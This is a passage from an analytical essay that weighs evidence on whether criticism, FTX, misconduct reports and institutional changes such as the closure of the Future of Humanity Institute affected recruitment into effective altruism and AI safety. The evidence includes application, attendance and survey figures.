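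ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for these increases. It gave researchers a powerful model to study and persuaded many people that advanced AI might arrive during their careers. Fear of AI and the money donors now spend on stipends and salaries would also attract applicants, and layoffs at technology companies may have helped. Any of these could hide a modest loss of applicants due to criticism. It would help to compare applications to MATS with applications to machine learning fellowships that pay similar stipends but have no link to effective altruism. If applications to those fellowships grew much faster, the field's reputation would be one possible reason.

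These figures also predate the worst of the hostility. People applied for the summer 2026 round around the beginning of the year, and MATS closed applications for its autumn round on 7 June, three months before Sankar called effective altruism a doomsday cult. MATS added the autumn round to its usual two, so the yearly total may rise in 2026 even if fewer people apply to each round.

### Conferences and student groups

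Effective altruism itself declined in 2023 and 2024. EA Global, its main conference series, is for people who already act on the movement's ideas. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, it had 5,988 applicants in 2022, 4,036 in 2023 and 3,460 in 2024, a fall of 42 per cent over two years. There were three conferences in each of those years. Even the 2024 total was more than double that of 2019, when there were only two conferences.

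All three conferences in 2022 took place before FTX collapsed, when money was plentiful. The organisers attribute the later decline partly to reduced help with travel costs, little marketing and "general trends in community building". They also suspect that people overestimated how hard it was to get in, although the centre accepted 84 per cent of applicants in 2024. They list neither FTX nor the critics, though "general trends" could include both. The evidence about money is more concrete. Each conference in 2022 and 2023 cost between $2 million and $3.6 million. In 2024, after the centre cut its spending, 216 people cancelled because they couldn't afford to attend.

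Attendance recovered the next year. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,943 people went to an EA Global conference in 2025, up from 2,294 in 2024. The London conference alone had 1,596, the most so far, according to *A reflection on EA Global London*. Li and colleagues, who work for the centre, attribute much of the increase to sending more emails and moving the American east coast event to New York. If a change of city can help raise attendance by more than a quarter, higher travel costs could have caused the earlier fall, even if criticism such as Torres's had no effect.

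Student groups also grew, mostly where the centre made a special effort. At a handful of pilot universities, 638 people came to introductory events in 2025, up from 205 the year before, and the number who finished an introductory course rose from 113 to 235. At the larger set of groups that get lighter support, the number who finished a course rose only from about 650 to about 700. The centre had revived several of the pilot groups, including the one at Stanford, so the movement had evidently declined on some campuses where it used to recruit.

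For two years, more people applied to train in AI safety while fewer applied to meet other effective altruists. We would expect this pattern if scandal had damaged the movement's reputation and ChatGPT had made AI safety work more attractive, but also if the centre had run out of money to pay for flights.

### What members said after FTX

In the 2020 EA Survey, people in the movement rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.26 out of 10. The average for 2022 was 7.16, but *EA Survey 2022* reports an average of 6.95 among those who answered after FTX collapsed. Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, found an average of 6.77 in the winter of 2023–24, down from 6.99 in their previous survey at the end of 2022. The total decline since 2020 is about half a point, less than a third of a standard deviation.

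Trust in leaders suffered more than trust in organisations. In December 2022 most members still trusted the movement's organisations, but over 30 per cent had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures, according to Rethink Priorities' *FTX community response survey results*. A year later 41 per cent agreed that effective altruism had a "vacuum of leadership", and 22 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities also found that 46 per cent wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had, while 26 per cent did not.

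Moss and colleagues asked members why they were dissatisfied. The most common reasons, each cited by roughly a fifth of the people who gave a reason, were how the movement ranks causes, its leadership, its record on diversity and inclusion, scandals, and too much attention to AI and the far future. Outside critics were not among the main reasons, but Torres, Gebru and Cremer had publicly made several of the same complaints. A member persuaded by Gebru's essay in Wired would presumably cite the attention to AI rather than Gebru, so the survey results don't show which members the critics persuaded and which already held these views.

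In the same survey, members were far more willing to give up the name than the work. While 31 per cent said they had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas, only about 4 per cent had stopped working on such projects. The true losses must be larger, because people who had left altogether were unlikely to fill in the survey.

### The reports of sexual misconduct

The "scandals" included allegations of sexual misconduct as well as FTX. In February 2023 Time published an investigation in which seven women described incidents within the movement ranging from harassment and coercion to assault. Some said that the community had handled their complaints badly, or that the overlap between work, housing and romantic life left them with few people to turn to. A month later Bloomberg Businessweek published similar accounts from women in the rationalist and AI safety circles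 of the San Francisco Bay Area. Most of these allegations have not been tested in court, and the articles left many of the accused unnamed.

The Centre for Effective Altruism said it had already acted on cases it knew about, for instance by banning people from its events. One man whose behaviour Time had described then identified himself, apologised and resigned from the board of Effective Ventures, the centre's parent organisation. The board hired an outside law firm to investigate his conduct and the centre's response to it. The centre's community liaison, who had known about one complaint since 2021, acknowledged that she had made mistakes in handling it.

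Nobody can say whether such misconduct was more common there than in university departments or technology companies, for example, because the journalists were looking for victims and not taking a sample. The reports could still deter a woman deciding whether to move to Berkeley for a fellowship. They came out between Rethink's surveys of late 2022 and late 2023, so they may explain part of the further fall in satisfaction. The failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Altman in November 2023 may also explain part of it, because many people blamed two directors with ties to effective altruism.

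Cremer had already urged the movement to protect whistleblowers, and the women's accounts of misconduct gave that proposal a new justification. But the accounts came from people inside or close to the movement, and would have damaged it even if Torres had never written anything.

### Dropping the label

Members joke about "EA adjacency", which means sharing the movement's ideas, friends and funders while claiming only to be near it. In *Building sustainable momentum*, the centre's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, and its chief of staff describe a job candidate who had avoided anything that would put "EA" on her CV until an April Fools' post mocking adjacency embarrassed her into applying. They also say that damage to the brand, "real and imagined", made some candidates for communications jobs nervous. The centre began 2025 with one full-time communications employee, hoped to have seven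 by the end of the year and finished with three. Hiring was difficult for other reasons too, including a small pool of suitable people, but this account is the nearest thing to direct evidence that the movement's reputation hurt recruitment.

Anthropic is the best-known example of an organization distancing itself from the effective altruist name. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Her husband, Karnofsky, did as much as anyone to build the movement, and her brother Dario was an early signatory of Giving What We Can's pledge. An anonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum soon accused the company of not being consistently honest about its connections to the movement. Torres makes a similar criticism, but this writer apparently wanted Anthropic to be proud of those connections.

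The usual defence is that most of Anthropic's staff never belonged to the effective altruism movement. This is very likely true, since the company has hired thousands of people since ChatGPT made AI a popular career, and an engineer who joined last year for the salary has nothing to conceal. It is a weaker defence of the founders. People can give a tenth of their income to charity without adopting a label, and they are free to leave a movement they once liked. But that answer would have given a reader who knew nothing about the Amodeis the wrong idea of how close they had been to effective altruism. It seems fair to call the answer evasive, but "concealment" is too strong, because anyone can look up the marriage and the pledge.

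Safety organisations vary in how they describe themselves. MATS calls itself an educational non-profit working on AI alignment and security, without mentioning effective altruism, but advertises its fellowships on the Effective Altruism Forum. It does not seem to be hiding the connection, since one of its directors writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that effective altruism and rationalism were "the movements that popularized AI safety". A group may also leave the movement out of its description because it wants to hire people who dislike effective altruism or, like most people, have never heard of it.

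Critics can call safety researchers cult members for using the effective altruist name, or accuse them of hiding something if they drop it. Researchers can avoid this problem by being precise about facts that bear on trust, such as who funds them and where their staff used to work, and relaxed about labels. Some organisations still don't mind being associated with effective altruism. MIT FutureTech (2026), a university research group that studies the economics of AI, announced on its website that eight of its members had attended EA Global in London that May.

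### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's closure of Bostrom's institute on 16 April 2024 looks like the critics' greatest success. Much longtermist thought began at the institute, and several people whom Torres attacked worked there.

The institute blames its closure on administration. According to a statement on its website, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Bostrom told the Guardian that it was "death by bureaucracy". The university said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided after such a review to close the institute, whose contribution to the field it called important.

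The freeze began a year before Torres's essays, two years before FTX collapsed and three years before Bostrom published his racist email, so none of these can have started the quarrel. They could still have affected how it ended. By late 2023, newspapers had covered the institute director's email, and a jury had just convicted the movement's most famous donor of fraud. A faculty already tired of the institute had little reason to rescue it. The university never gave a specific reason, so the influence of these events can be neither confirmed nor ruled out, but the critics' part was at most secondary.

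The freeze did more harm to recruitment than the closure. For nearly four years, one of the few places where a philosopher could work full time on existential risk was unable to hire anyone. Much of the work continued elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, had begun inside the institute but left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation, free to make its own hires.

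### People who never applied

The figures so far cover only people who had some involvement with the field. They leave out anyone who dismissed AI safety at 22 because they associated it with eugenics, and so never applied to MATS, went to EA Global or filled in the EA Survey.

The field is most likely to lose recruits who are drawn to AI ethics. A doctoral student who audits medical software for racial bias, for example, knows how to find failures that a company's own tests have missed, and checking a model for dangerous behaviour requires the same skill. But if her supervisor admires Gebru, her friends think longtermists are cranks with rich patrons, and she has read Bostrom's email, she may never look at a safety job. Neither she nor anyone else will record this as a decision.

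Criticism may also have attracted some people. A researcher who would never have joined a group of Oxford philosophers might be comfortable in a field where fewer colleagues call themselves effective altruists and more test products already in public use. Surveys of the movement's members can't identify the outsiders whom criticism attracted or those it put off. Field's survey reached machine learning researchers outside the movement, but he didn't ask whether they had ever considered working on safety or what had put them off.
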